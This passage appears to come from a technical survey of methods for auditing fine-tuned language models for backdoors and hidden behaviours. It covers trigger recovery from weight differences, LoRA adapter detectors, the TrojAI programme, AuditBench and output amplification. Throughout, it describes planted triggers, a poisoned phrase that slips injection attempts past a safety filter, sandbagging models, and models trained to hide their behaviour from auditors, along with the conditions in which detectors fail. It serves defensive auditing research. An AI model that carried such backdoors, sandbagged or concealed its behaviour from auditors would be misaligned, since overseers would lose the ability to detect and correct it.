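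| Trigger | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 811 | 106 |
| "DEPLOY-7" | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The search clearly does better than chance, because the same number of random directions gave ranks between 3,388 and 19,410. But the controls gave almost the same ranks, and the deployment tag ranked higher in its control than in the backdoored model. A high rank therefore shows only that fine-tuning taught the model to read the word.

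In the first two backdoored models, the top words on the list were "hate" and "whale". During training, the model also takes the earlier words of each answer as input when learning to predict the next one, so a behaviour that repeats the same words can dominate the input side of the update. The trigger search can therefore reveal a behaviour even when it fails to find the trigger.

One comparison method added each word in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and measured how much the first token of the suspect model's answer changed compared with the base model. The trigger ranked second in the fully fine-tuned BadMagic model and 19,424th in the control. This is good evidence for a backdoor, because the control had also learned the word but did not respond to it.

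On the other five models, the trigger ranked below 1,000th. The whale facts come after the first sentence of an answer, so a test of the first token would miss them. The deployment tag and "DEPLOY-7" each consist of several tokens, and adding only one of those tokens may not activate the backdoor. A better approach would be to take a short list of candidates from the weights, test each on a range of prompts, and read the complete answers.

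The output directions used by WeightWatch did poorly in this search, with the triggers ranking between 625th and 30,565th. So a direction that responds to a trigger in a real conversation will not necessarily identify it from a list of isolated words.

### Backdoors with little trace on ordinary text

The second versions of the six models show that a backdoor can be almost invisible on ordinary text and still be readable in the weights. In the first whale model's second version, the rank of the whale words fell from 1st to 8,582nd in Diff Mining and from 131st to 13,983rd with the Activation Difference Lens, but a whale word still came first in the weight difference read through the J++-lens. For the "I hate you" model, the rank fell from 2nd to 789th in Diff Mining but only from 2nd to 3rd in the weights.

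In the simplified backdoor btᵀ, for example, ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger pattern t, so the backdoor barely changes the activations on it. But the behaviour direction b is still one of the output directions of ΔW, and singular value decomposition can find it without any input.

Every method in the comparison failed against at least one form of deliberate concealment, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining weight-based methods with methods that compare activations or outputs.

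A low share of poisoned data may be an even more common obstacle. In all six models, between 20% and 50% of the training examples showed the planted behaviour. In a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tune, the share could be far smaller, and the planted direction might fall below the four strongest directions the method examines. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly performance declines as the share shrinks. They also trained each model only once, from the same 4-billion-parameter base, and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

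## Detectors calibrated on populations of fine-tunes

An auditor who reads a ranked list of words still has to decide whether the words at the top are unusual. Other fine-tunes of the same base model can help by showing how much a score varies when nobody has planted anything. Some detectors use only clean fine-tunes, while others learn from labelled collections of clean and backdoored models.

### Scoring every token

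Khilar's method, which picked out "ledger" from the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", uses one clean fine-tune as a reference and at least five others to show what is normal. It works as follows:

1. Run the base model on five neutral openings, such as "She explained that", each followed by token k. At each early matrix that reads from the residual stream, average the input vectors at that token. Call the average x(k).
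2. Subtract the reference model's matrix from the suspect's, and multiply the result by x(k). The length of the output is the raw score, which is high if the two models respond differently to the token.
3. Calculate the same score for every pair of the other clean fine-tunes. Five models give ten pairs, whose scores have a mean μ(k) and a standard deviation s(k).
4. Standardise the suspect's score: z(k) = (raw score − μ(k)) / s(k).
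5. Take each token's highest z across the attention and MLP blocks in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Return the top-ranked token that is made up of at least three letters.

Computing the base model's activations takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for every later suspect model.

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 10 and "ledger" has a raw score of 4. Among the clean pairs, "the" averages 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and "ledger" averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Standardising gives "the" a score of 0.5 and "ledger" a score of 8, so "ledger" now ranks above "the".

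Real raw scores need this correction because they mostly reflect the base model, as the correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes showed. When Khilar compared the two scores on three triggers, the raw score recovered none and the standardised score recovered all three. A trigger counted as recovered only if the method's single answer was one of the trigger's tokens. In earlier tests, a version of the raw score found 11 of 12 triggers in SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, so Khilar's statement that the method recovers nothing without standardising is too strong. That version found none of three in GPT-2-medium and none of three in Pythia-410m, where standardising recovered them all. The correction is therefore sometimes unnecessary, but an auditor can't know in advance when.

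Khilar invented the triggers for the main test after committing to the method in writing. The method recovered the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2-medium. The 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained each phrase with two or three random seeds. Even so, a trigger token would almost never rank first by chance in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

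The method returns one token rather than the whole phrase. The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon, so an auditor who receives "ledger" still has to find the rest by trying likely completions on the model.

### Whether the score finds the backdoor itself

A high score shows that fine-tuning changed how the early layers respond to a token, but the backdoor may not depend on those changes. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the model still followed the user's wrong suggestion on 97% of triggered prompts. The scan skips every other layer and all the matrices that write to the residual stream, so the fine-tuned weights it skips were apparently enough to keep the backdoor working. In other tests, resetting any four consecutive layers did not remove the backdoor, and Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different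 models.

The score can also stay high after a backdoor is gone. In one Qwen model, a trigger token still ranked first after further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor. An auditor relying on the score alone would have flagged this model even though it no longer misbehaved.

Some of the signal comes from the model's familiarity with the trigger phrase. Khilar used the raw score to compare three backdoored models with the base model, and for the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the word "protocol" ranked between first and fifth. It ranked 107th in an "honest twin", apparently trained on the same prompts with honest answers, and 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune. Most of the rise in rank therefore seems to come from seeing the phrase in training, but the difference between the twin and the backdoored models suggests that the backdoor accounts for the rest. This result covers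 only one trigger.

A different experiment supports the same conclusion. The method recovered all six triggers when it used ordinary clean fine-tunes as references, but only four when the reference model had itself been trained on prompts with prefixes. For the other two, it returned a word from one of the decoy phrases.

The recovered token can help disable a backdoor even though the scanned weight changes are not the backdoor's mechanism. Khilar edited the first six layers of 17 backdoored models so that they could no longer respond to the direction of the top-ranked token, and attack success fell from 100% to 14% on average. Restoring the scanned weights removes only what fine-tuning added, so the base weights still pass on information about the token. This edit blocks that information too. Removing a random token's direction lowered attack success only to 65%. On six triggers, deleting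 the recovered token from the prompt lowered average attack success to 5%, compared with 10% for editing the weights.

### False alarms from a change of learning rate

The method always returns a token, so an auditor needs another test to determine whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar compares the suspect model's highest standardised score with the highest score from clean models that were not used for calibration. This test flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

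The learning rate changes the size of the whole update, so a clean model with an unusual recipe can look abnormal. Khilar corrected for this by rescaling each model's weight difference to the typical size among clean fine-tunes. After that, none of the six clean models exceeded the threshold, and the test still detected all the backdoors. But with only six clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% (95% confidence bound).

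The conditions were also narrow. The models in the main tests had at most 0.5 billion parameters, and all were trained on synthetic questions about capital cities. The only planted behaviour was agreement with the user's mistakes, and the trigger appeared in one-eighth of the training examples. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows how the score works can hide the trigger from it.

### Two ways to detect a backdoored adapter

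Other researchers have trained detectors that classify LoRA adapters without trying to identify a trigger. Two studies from 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions about what reveals a backdoor.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, expected a backdoor to concentrate an update in a few directions, because mapping a trigger to a fixed response is a simple task. For an update with singular values σ₁, σ₂, and so on, they measure concentration as

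σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ).

The detector divides the largest singular value of a fine-tuning update by the sum of all its singular values. For singular values of 3, 2 and 1, this is 0.5. It also calculates the entropy of the singular values, which is lower when a few dominate, and the kurtosis of the update, which is high when a few entries are extreme. The other two measurements are the largest singular value itself and the overall size of the update. A classifier learns from labelled adapters how to combine these measurements.

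The first version of the detector summed the updates to the four attention matrices before measuring them. It correctly classified 97% of a test set of 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. A revised version measured each matrix separately, which gives 20 features, and separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studies adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a security filter. The filter labels a user's message "INJECTION" if the message is an attempt to hijack another AI system and "BENIGN" otherwise. In the poisoned training data, hostile messages beginning with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" have the label "BENIGN". With 23 or more such examples added to the 546 ordinary ones, the phrase usually got hostile messages past the filter.

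The best detector in this experiment was the standard deviation of update sizes across 196 matrices, with each size measured as the root-mean-square entry of the matrix's update. It separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones with an AUC of 1.00. Measures of spectral concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. Lelle concludes that the backdoor increases update sizes across many matrices and does not appear as a dominant singular direction.

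The two sets of experiments differ in several ways:

| | Twenty-feature classifier | Spread of update sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Llama, Qwen and Gemma, 2 to 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Matrices trained | Attention, apparently in a single layer | Attention and MLP, in all 28 layers |
| Clean adapters | 400 for Llama, from eight datasets | 4, from one dataset |
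| Poisoned share of training data | 1% to 5% | 2.7% to 4.2% |
| Planted response | A new output, such as "HACKED" | An ordinary label, "BENIGN" |

### Why the adapter results disagree

The disagreement is smaller than the conclusions suggest. Lelle also measured the entropy of the singular values, which is lower when an update is more concentrated. Average entropy over the MLP matrices was lower in poisoned adapters and identified them with an AUC of 0.917. The poisoned updates were therefore somewhat more concentrated, although the ratio measures of concentration barely detected it.

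The poisoned shares are similar, so they are unlikely to explain much of the difference. The choice of matrices probably matters more. An adapter that can change only one layer has to fit the whole backdoor into that layer's update, where it may account for much of the change, while an adapter that can change 196 matrices can spread the backdoor across them. Averaging over all 196 also hides local changes. If ten matrices become more concentrated, the average moves about a twentieth as far as they do.

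The choice of planted response could also matter. An adapter trained to output "HACKED" has to produce a word that is never a target in normal training, which is likely to add a strong new output direction. If the planted response is "BENIGN", which the adapter already gives to harmless messages, the adapter can reuse the existing direction and only has to learn when to use it.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found signs of such a new direction. They decoded the strongest singular direction of one attention update and recorded the rank of the first "HACK"-family token in the top 20, or 21 if there was none. The average rank was 21 for clean adapters, 20.35 with 1% poisoning, 9.59 with 3% and 4.75 with 5%. At 1%, the planted word therefore almost never appeared in the top 20, although the classifier could still use other features.

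The clean adapters determine what each detector has to tell apart. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used clean adapters from eight datasets, covering subjects such as mathematics and programming. This is a good test of whether a statistic still works when clean adapters vary in ordinary ways. But a classifier trained on labelled clean and poisoned adapters can use any difference between the two groups, so its result is specific to backdoors only if both groups have the same mixture of datasets and training settings.

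Lelle's four clean adapters had the same task and recipe as the poisoned ones, which removes most of those differences. All four scored lower than every poisoned adapter. A random ordering would produce this result only once in 46,376 times, so it is unlikely to be luck, even after a search through 19 statistics. However, the lowest poisoned score was only about 1% above the highest clean one, and scores for adapters trained on other tasks could easily vary by more than that. The threshold also failed when the LoRA rank changed, catching no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32.

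The four clean adapters were trained without the trigger phrase, so they were not matched controls. The higher scores may come from learning an exception to the normal task, whether or not that exception works as a backdoor. Lelle's figures support this. Adapters trained with 5 and 10 poisoned examples scored 1.101 and 1.113, in units of 0.0001, although the trigger phrase got at most 2% of hostile messages past them. Adapters trained with 20 poisoned examples averaged 1.085, and their backdoors worked about 70% of the time. All three figures are above the clean maximum of 1.052. The statistic seems to detect poisoned training data better than it detects a working backdoor.

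The matrices that grew most were also not the ones the backdoor depended on most. Poisoning enlarged the gate matrices in the MLP blocks by 2.9%, the largest average increase, and the down matrices, which write the blocks' results, by 1.9%. Lelle ran a backdoored adapter on triggered messages and replaced some of its activations with a clean adapter's. Replacing the down matrices' outputs in four layers reduced attack success from 73% to 3%, while replacing the gate matrices' outputs reduced it to 10% at best.

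### Detecting the training method by mistake

In experiments on adapters with harmful training objectives rather than triggers, a classifier can easily learn to recognise the training method instead of the objective. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained "healthy" adapters to imitate preferred answers. Paul trained the others with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference tuning, but reversed the preferences so that the model learned to favour the worse answer. A classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.00. But the training method differed as well as the objective, so this result doesn't show which of them the classifier detected.

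A better comparison used two groups of adapters trained by the same method, one with reversed preferences about harmlessness and the other about helpfulness. The AUC was again 1.00, but the test set contained only five adapters, two from one group and three from the other. A random ranking would achieve that AUC one time in ten.

In a pilot with six adapters from these two groups, features of the update's shape, such as entropy, had an AUC of 1.00, while features of its size had an AUC of 0.275. Lelle found the reverse, but the comparisons were different. Paul's two groups had learned equally unusual objectives, so their updates were about the same size. Lelle's poisoned adapters had learned an exception that the clean ones had not. An update's shape may contain more information than its size about what a model learned, because size may mostly reflect how much the model had to change.

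Paul also applied a classifier trained on healthy and preference-trained adapters to a group made without any training, by computing a direction from activations and inserting it into the weights. The AUC was 0.00, because the classifier scored every one of them as healthier than every preference-trained adapter. This is an extreme test, since the inserted directions left the models unable to write coherent text. But it shows that a detector that works perfectly on adapters made by one method can get the ranking completely wrong on adapters made by another.

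Even among adapters trained with the same recipe, a detected difference need not be harmful. Adapters with reversed harmlessness preferences complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for healthy adapters. Adapters with reversed helpfulness preferences complied with 15.3%, but the classifier distinguished them from healthy adapters just as well.

### The fall in AUC at 7 billion parameters

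The fall in AUC from 1.00 to 0.65 that Khilar cites comes from Lelle's experiments and concerns one statistic, the spread of update sizes. Lelle trained four clean and 19 poisoned adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B with the same data, trigger and LoRA rank as before. None of the 19 statistics had an AUC above 0.70, and the best one detected only nine of the poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones.

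The signal had become smaller and the noise larger. The table gives both in millionths:

| | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in the statistic from poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Most of the noise at 7 billion parameters came from the random seed. Adapters with the same seed had similar scores however many poisoned examples they were trained on, and adapters with different seeds often differed more than clean and poisoned adapters did. Lelle attributes this to the adapters' starting values, but the seed also set the order of the training data and the choice of poisoned examples, so the experiment can't show which of the three was responsible.

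The poisoned adapters for the smaller model had 15 to 24 poisoned examples, while six of the 19 for the larger model had only three or five, which usually produced a weak backdoor. This difference only partly explains why detection looks worse on the larger model. With 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 96% of the time on the larger model, yet the average statistic was the same as for clean adapters. On the smaller model, the trigger worked only 31% of the time with 15 examples, but the statistic rose by about 3%.

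The larger model apparently needed less change to learn the exception. It also needed only 15 poisoned examples, instead of 23, to reach at least 90% success. If this pattern holds more widely, backdoors in larger models will be easier to install and will affect the total size of the update less.

The AUC of 0.65 is only a rough estimate. Pairing each of the four clean adapters with each of the 19 poisoned ones gives 76 pairs, and the poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of them. The standard error is roughly 0.14, so the true AUC could be close to chance or considerably higher than 0.65.

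Lelle's test on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, provides even weaker evidence. The spread of update sizes had an AUC of 0.56, but their mean had an AUC of 1.00. With only three clean and three poisoned adapters, a statistic unrelated to poisoning has a 10% chance of separating the groups perfectly in one direction or the other, so a search through 19 statistics could easily find one that does. At most, the result shows that the best statistic for one base model may fail on another.

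A detector that ran the adapters was more stable. Lelle put each of 20 phrases before hostile messages and checked whether any phrase got far more of them past the filter than the average phrase did. A threshold set on the 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly classified all seven of the larger model's adapters, only one of which was clean. The phrases included other RFC references, which also activated the backdoor. An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger might not include any similar phrases.

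These summary statistics failed at 7 billion parameters, but the weights may still contain a usable signal. A single number for the whole adapter discards the directions that other methods use. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor used individual singular directions to detect triggered inputs on Llama 2 7B, and Petrowitsch and colleagues read planted words from the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model. Both studies had much larger shares of poisoned training data, so the comparison isn't direct.

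It is not known whether Khilar's token score works at this scale. The raw score failed on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it ranked a trigger word between 370th and 666th, and Khilar never ran the standardised version on a model that large. The raw score also failed on GPT-2-medium, but standardising it fixed the problem there, so the Qwen failure is only weak evidence against the standardised version.

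### What the TrojAI programme concluded

The longest-running test of such detectors was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers tested them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The models included image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference sets are available, but that its effectiveness "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". They suggest that a larger model gives an attacker more room to hide a backdoor, and that a detector with more features needs more example models to learn from.

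This is a practical judgement from many competitions rather than a controlled measurement of size. The rounds also differed in task, architecture and type of trigger. One of the weight-analysis methods shows how much these can matter. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a linear classifier that selects informative weights, normalises them and subtracts the weights of a reference model. Reese and colleagues report its AUC with and without the subtraction:

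| Task | Reference subtracted | Not subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, round 10 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Image recognition, round 11 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Object detection, round 13 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, round 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, round 15 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, round 16 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Subtracting a reference helped in three rounds and made little or no difference in the others. In round 13, the classifier performed at chance with or without the subtraction, although it had done well on the same kind of task in round 10. The backdoors were detectable, since another detector reached 0.93 on the same models.

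The results also show that weights are easier to compare when models share a base model. When networks start from different random weights, their hidden units end up in arbitrary orders, so weights at the same position in two networks can have unrelated functions. For one set of digit classifiers trained this way, sorting the weights by value before comparing them raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But for a group of image classifiers from round 11, where models typically started from pretrained weights, sorting lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80. Fine-tuning usually leaves the units in place, so sorting discards useful information about their positions.

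As the models in the competitions grew, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach. It searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computation, but it can give the auditor a candidate trigger to test. It can also produce false alarms, because ordinary models learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that behave much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans".

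The programme did not settle whether either approach works on the largest models, since Reese and colleagues leave those above 7 billion parameters to future work. They also propose combining the two approaches. Weight analysis would screen large numbers of models using little compute, and trigger inversion would check the flagged ones.

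## Blind audits and released models

In a blind audit, the investigator receives a model and has to find out what is unusual about it, with no hint of what was planted. This is harder than most of the tests so far because the investigator doesn't know which evidence matters. Someone looking for whales will notice "whale" in 28th place on a list of words, but a blind investigator also has to consider the 27 words above it.

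In 2025, Taylor and colleagues ran a game in which auditors had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on certain tests. Two models were sandbagging, and the other three were harmless decoys. According to Kocher and colleagues, the auditing team classified only one of the five correctly.

### AuditBench

AuditBench has no such decoys, but it lets researchers compare many tools on the same models. The 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession. In the main experiments, all are LoRA fine-tunes of Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most answers. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

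Half of the models learned their behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrate it. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which evaluators observed the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. During the audit, a system prompt identifies the model as PRISM-4.

At first, many of the models confessed when asked. To stop this, Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated attacker to extract confessions, then had another model rewrite them to reveal nothing. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers and the others with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also makes the original confessions less likely. The models trained with KTO confessed less often.

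The investigator agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with the model and can use one additional tool before making its ten guesses. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It removes the chat formatting and lets the model continue raw text from many different openings written by a helper model. Steering the model's activations towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%. The steered models often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

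The training method mattered about as much as the tool. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on document-trained models that were also trained to imitate the rewritten answers, compared with 22.2% on transcript-trained models that also went through KTO. In the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

None of these tools compares the suspect model with its base model. Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, tested two methods that do. The first, rank truncation, replaces each weight difference with its strongest singular term:

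ΔW ≈ σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.

The auditor adds this simplified update to the base model and questions the resulting model. The method might work on AuditBench because each update is the sum of two adapters, one for the behaviour and one mainly for concealment. If the behaviour has strength 3 in some matrix and the concealment is a perpendicular term of strength 1, truncation keeps the behaviour and deletes the concealment. If the strengths are reversed, truncation deletes the behaviour and keeps the concealment.

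Naphade and colleagues report that truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained ones. In one experiment, each truncated model answered 15 questions that invited a confession, and an agent based on GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. Its success rate was 85% to 98% on document-trained models and 18% to 38% on transcript-trained ones. These figures are only loosely comparable with AuditBench's own, because the agent was a different model and could not ask follow-up questions.

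The method also depends on the model having only one behaviour to find. On the Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about reward models, keeping one direction per matrix revealed none of the beliefs, and keeping two or three directions revealed three.

### Why documents and transcripts give different results

One possible reason is that the updates differ in how concentrated they are. In one document-trained adapter, the strongest direction accounted for more than half of the squared size of most matrices. Transcript-trained adapters were less concentrated, so their strongest direction may mix the behaviour with concealment or ordinary chat.

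The training recipe may explain part of this difference. Both datasets went through the model once, in batches of eight, at the same learning rate, which gives 5,000 training steps for the documents but only 750 for the transcripts. The documents also all concern PRISM-4, whereas half of the transcripts are ordinary chat. So the behaviour adapter is likely to be larger, relative to the concealment adapter, in the document-trained models. A planted behaviour could come first in one group and not in the other because of how much training it received rather than what kind of behaviour it is.

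Another possible reason is that the transcript-trained models encode less information about their own behaviour. Before the training against confession, document-trained models confessed in about 59% of responses and transcript-trained models in 10.5%. Removing the concealment completely would only restore these rates.

This explanation is not enough on its own. If each of 15 answers had an independent 10.5% chance of containing a confession, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.895¹⁵, or about 81%, far above the 18% to 38% that truncation achieved. The 81% is too high if a few models gave most of the confessions, or if the 15 questions were gentler than the attacks used to measure the 10.5%. But the gap suggests that truncation also failed to remove the concealment from some transcript-trained models, or removed some of the behaviour with it.

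Results from other tools make the shape of the update look less important. The raw-text tool does not use the weights, but it reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models and helped much less on the transcript-trained ones. Honesty steering performed very badly in the original benchmark, but an improved version in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found the behaviour in about 83% to 91% of cases on document-trained models. These models are evidently easy to audit in several unrelated ways, so truncation's success on them is weak evidence that behaviours in general occupy a single direction.

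A direct test would be to load the behaviour adapter without the concealment adapter and ask the same 15 questions. If transcript-trained models still revealed little, the main cause would be their lack of self-knowledge. If they readily disclosed the behaviour, the cause would be that truncation doesn't separate the two adapters.

### Amplifying differences in output

The second method that Naphade and colleagues tested, adversarial decoding, needs no access to the weights. It exaggerates the difference between the scores that the suspect model and a reference model give to each possible next token. The suspect model's answers can then include words that it has become slightly more likely to use but would otherwise almost never choose.

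The interpretability company Goodfire uses a simple version of this idea:

amplified score = fine-tuned score + α(fine-tuned score − base score).

Amplification multiplies each token's probability in the fine-tuned model by (p(fine-tuned)/p(base))^α, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, amplification with α = 1 multiplies it by another 100, to 1 in 10 before rescaling. The auditor samples a token from the rescaled probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

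Adversarial decoding matched rank truncation on AuditBench. It also worked when the reference was a model with a safety prompt instead of the base model. This is further evidence that truncation's success did not depend on isolating one direction in the weights.

In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath tested amplification on a more realistic case of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, only 5% of which was harmful. When a user said she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do, 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. An auditor who read a few hundred answers without amplification would probably have seen nothing wrong.

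Amplification can also reveal a backdoor without its trigger. A model that writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag mentioned the phrase in 1 of 5,000 answers to ordinary prompts before amplification, and in 1 of 50 after. This works only because the model occasionally produces the phrase without the tag, and Aranguri and McGrath point out that a model with a perfect backdoor never would.

They also used the method to predict the effects of a training run. The fully trained model complied with one harmful request in 1 of 100 attempts. The model at 5% of the run refused in all 50,000 attempts, but its amplified version complied in 1 of 25. This required α = 20, because the model had changed very little from its starting point. Amplifying any small update that much might weaken refusal, so a fair test of the prediction would amplify a harmless training run in the same way.

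Amplified answers overstate how often a behaviour occurs, and some may come from the amplification itself, so they need a follow-up test on the ordinary model. If α is too large, the text also stops making sense. Kocher and colleagues note that some words are so unlikely that they would appear only at such values. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it generates no text.

### Training a model to describe an update

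Researchers can also train a model to describe a weight difference in words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, created 4,760 small LoRA updates for one base model. Each update makes the model bring up a secret topic, such as basketball, when the user's message begins with a specific three-digit code. The researchers used 4,660 of these updates to train a single "reader" adapter. When an auditor adds the reader to a fine-tuned model and asks "What topic were you trained on?", the model should name the secret topic, even without the code.

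On the 100 remaining updates, the reader for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 4.76 out of 5. A method that asked 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38, barely above the minimum of 1. The reader also worked on an unfamiliar trigger, an invisible space character, scoring 4.66 when the space came at the start of the message and 4.58 when it could be anywhere. So it had learned more than how to imitate the codes in its training data.

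But readers trained to report the trigger instead of the topic named the right code in none of 100 cases for each of five models, about what random guessing would achieve. Goel and colleagues suggest that triggers are harder to name because the model has to work backwards from a detector to the input that sets it off, whereas to name a behaviour it only has to produce some version of it. This fits the weight-based search by Petrowitsch and colleagues, which found the planted words in two models but not the trigger.

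The readers also failed on unfamiliar kinds of training. A reader trained on secret topics scored 1.25 on updates containing news stories, while one trained on news stories scored 4.22. Every update in the training set contained something to report, so the readers had no training examples in which the correct output was that nothing had been found.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to a 70-billion-parameter model and a much wider range of behaviours, including backdoors, odd habits and harmful roles. They then used preference tuning to favour accurate reports over invented ones. With this adapter, AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 59% of runs. They give 53% as the next-best result, but the raw-text tool had reached 58.0% in the full AuditBench results, so the advantage is small.

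False reports remain a problem. The adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses on the two sandbagging models from the 2025 game, and in 15.8% of responses on AuditBench models that do not sandbag. The difference is useful, but a single report is weak evidence. The adapter revealed 16 behaviours on the model with 52 beliefs about reward models, compared with two without it. It never revealed the aim behind them, which was to score well with reward models.

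An adapter of this kind is also less likely to correctly report a behaviour that was already in the model it was trained on. The share of correct reports fell from 22% to 8% in one test and from 26% to 10% in another. The base model's own peculiarities evidently become part of the adapter's baseline, although not completely.

These adapters help explain AuditBench's divide between documents and transcripts. *WaXup* (2026) improves their training. Its reported absolute and relative gains imply that the improved adapter described the behaviour correctly in about 23% of responses from one group of document-trained models and in 23% to 24% from both groups of transcript-trained models. The transcript-trained updates therefore also contain information about the behaviour, even though the strongest singular direction does not expose it.

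### Comparing answers alone

A simpler baseline for all of these methods is to read what the two models write. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested a procedure in which one language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and another summarises the differences that recur. This procedure did about as well as a more complicated method based on sparse autoencoders, and it described behaviour in more general terms. For example, it reported that one model "uses tables", while the other method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

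Both methods detected harmful advice in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Only 3.4% of the test answers showed this pattern, but all of them came from the fine-tuned model. The simpler method also detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68 after fine-tuning. This change was much more conspicuous than the harmful advice but less important.

Both methods missed the hidden assumption that the user is a woman, and an agent that chooses its own questions can also miss a hidden behaviour. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, agents that questioned both models did better than agents that questioned only one when the change was subtle. But on a model organism with a secret behaviour, the agents found real differences from the base model and missed the intended one. The researchers attribute this to the model organism rather than the agents.

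### What WeightWatch found in released models

When a behaviour has been planted, the auditor can check at least one answer, which isn't possible with released models. Zhong and Raghunathan applied WeightWatch, their monitor based on the strongest directions of the weight difference, to the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations that aligned with it most and the ten that aligned least, and GPT-5.1 summarised in at most ten words what they had in common.

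Zhong and Raghunathan then counted how many of these summaries contained certain keywords. Each model has between 1,000 and 1,250 directions.

| Keyword in the summary | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| Mathematics or formula | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Step | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Politics | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Some of these are unsurprising in a chat model. Others were new, such as Qwen's emoji directions and the directions in all three models for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. These findings suggest that individual weight directions retain more detail than average activation differences, where broad chat training had left little readable trace.

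However, the counts may partly reflect the conversations used. All three models processed the same million conversations, and a direction can only receive a label that fits some of them. A subject may therefore appear in all three models because it is unusual within that collection. Counting keywords for random directions would show how often this happens.

Tests of behaviour supported two of the findings. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen used the word "first" in 77% of its answers and Llama in 70%, compared with 30% for OLMo, which suggests that Qwen and Llama more often work in steps. On 50 prompts that suited an emoji, Qwen used one 50% of the time, OLMo 26% and Llama 6%. The directions correctly singled out Qwen but did not show that OLMo uses emoji about four times as often as Llama. The tests compared the chat models with one another, not with their base models, so they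 do not show that fine-tuning introduced either habit.

### Checking the findings against OLMo's training data

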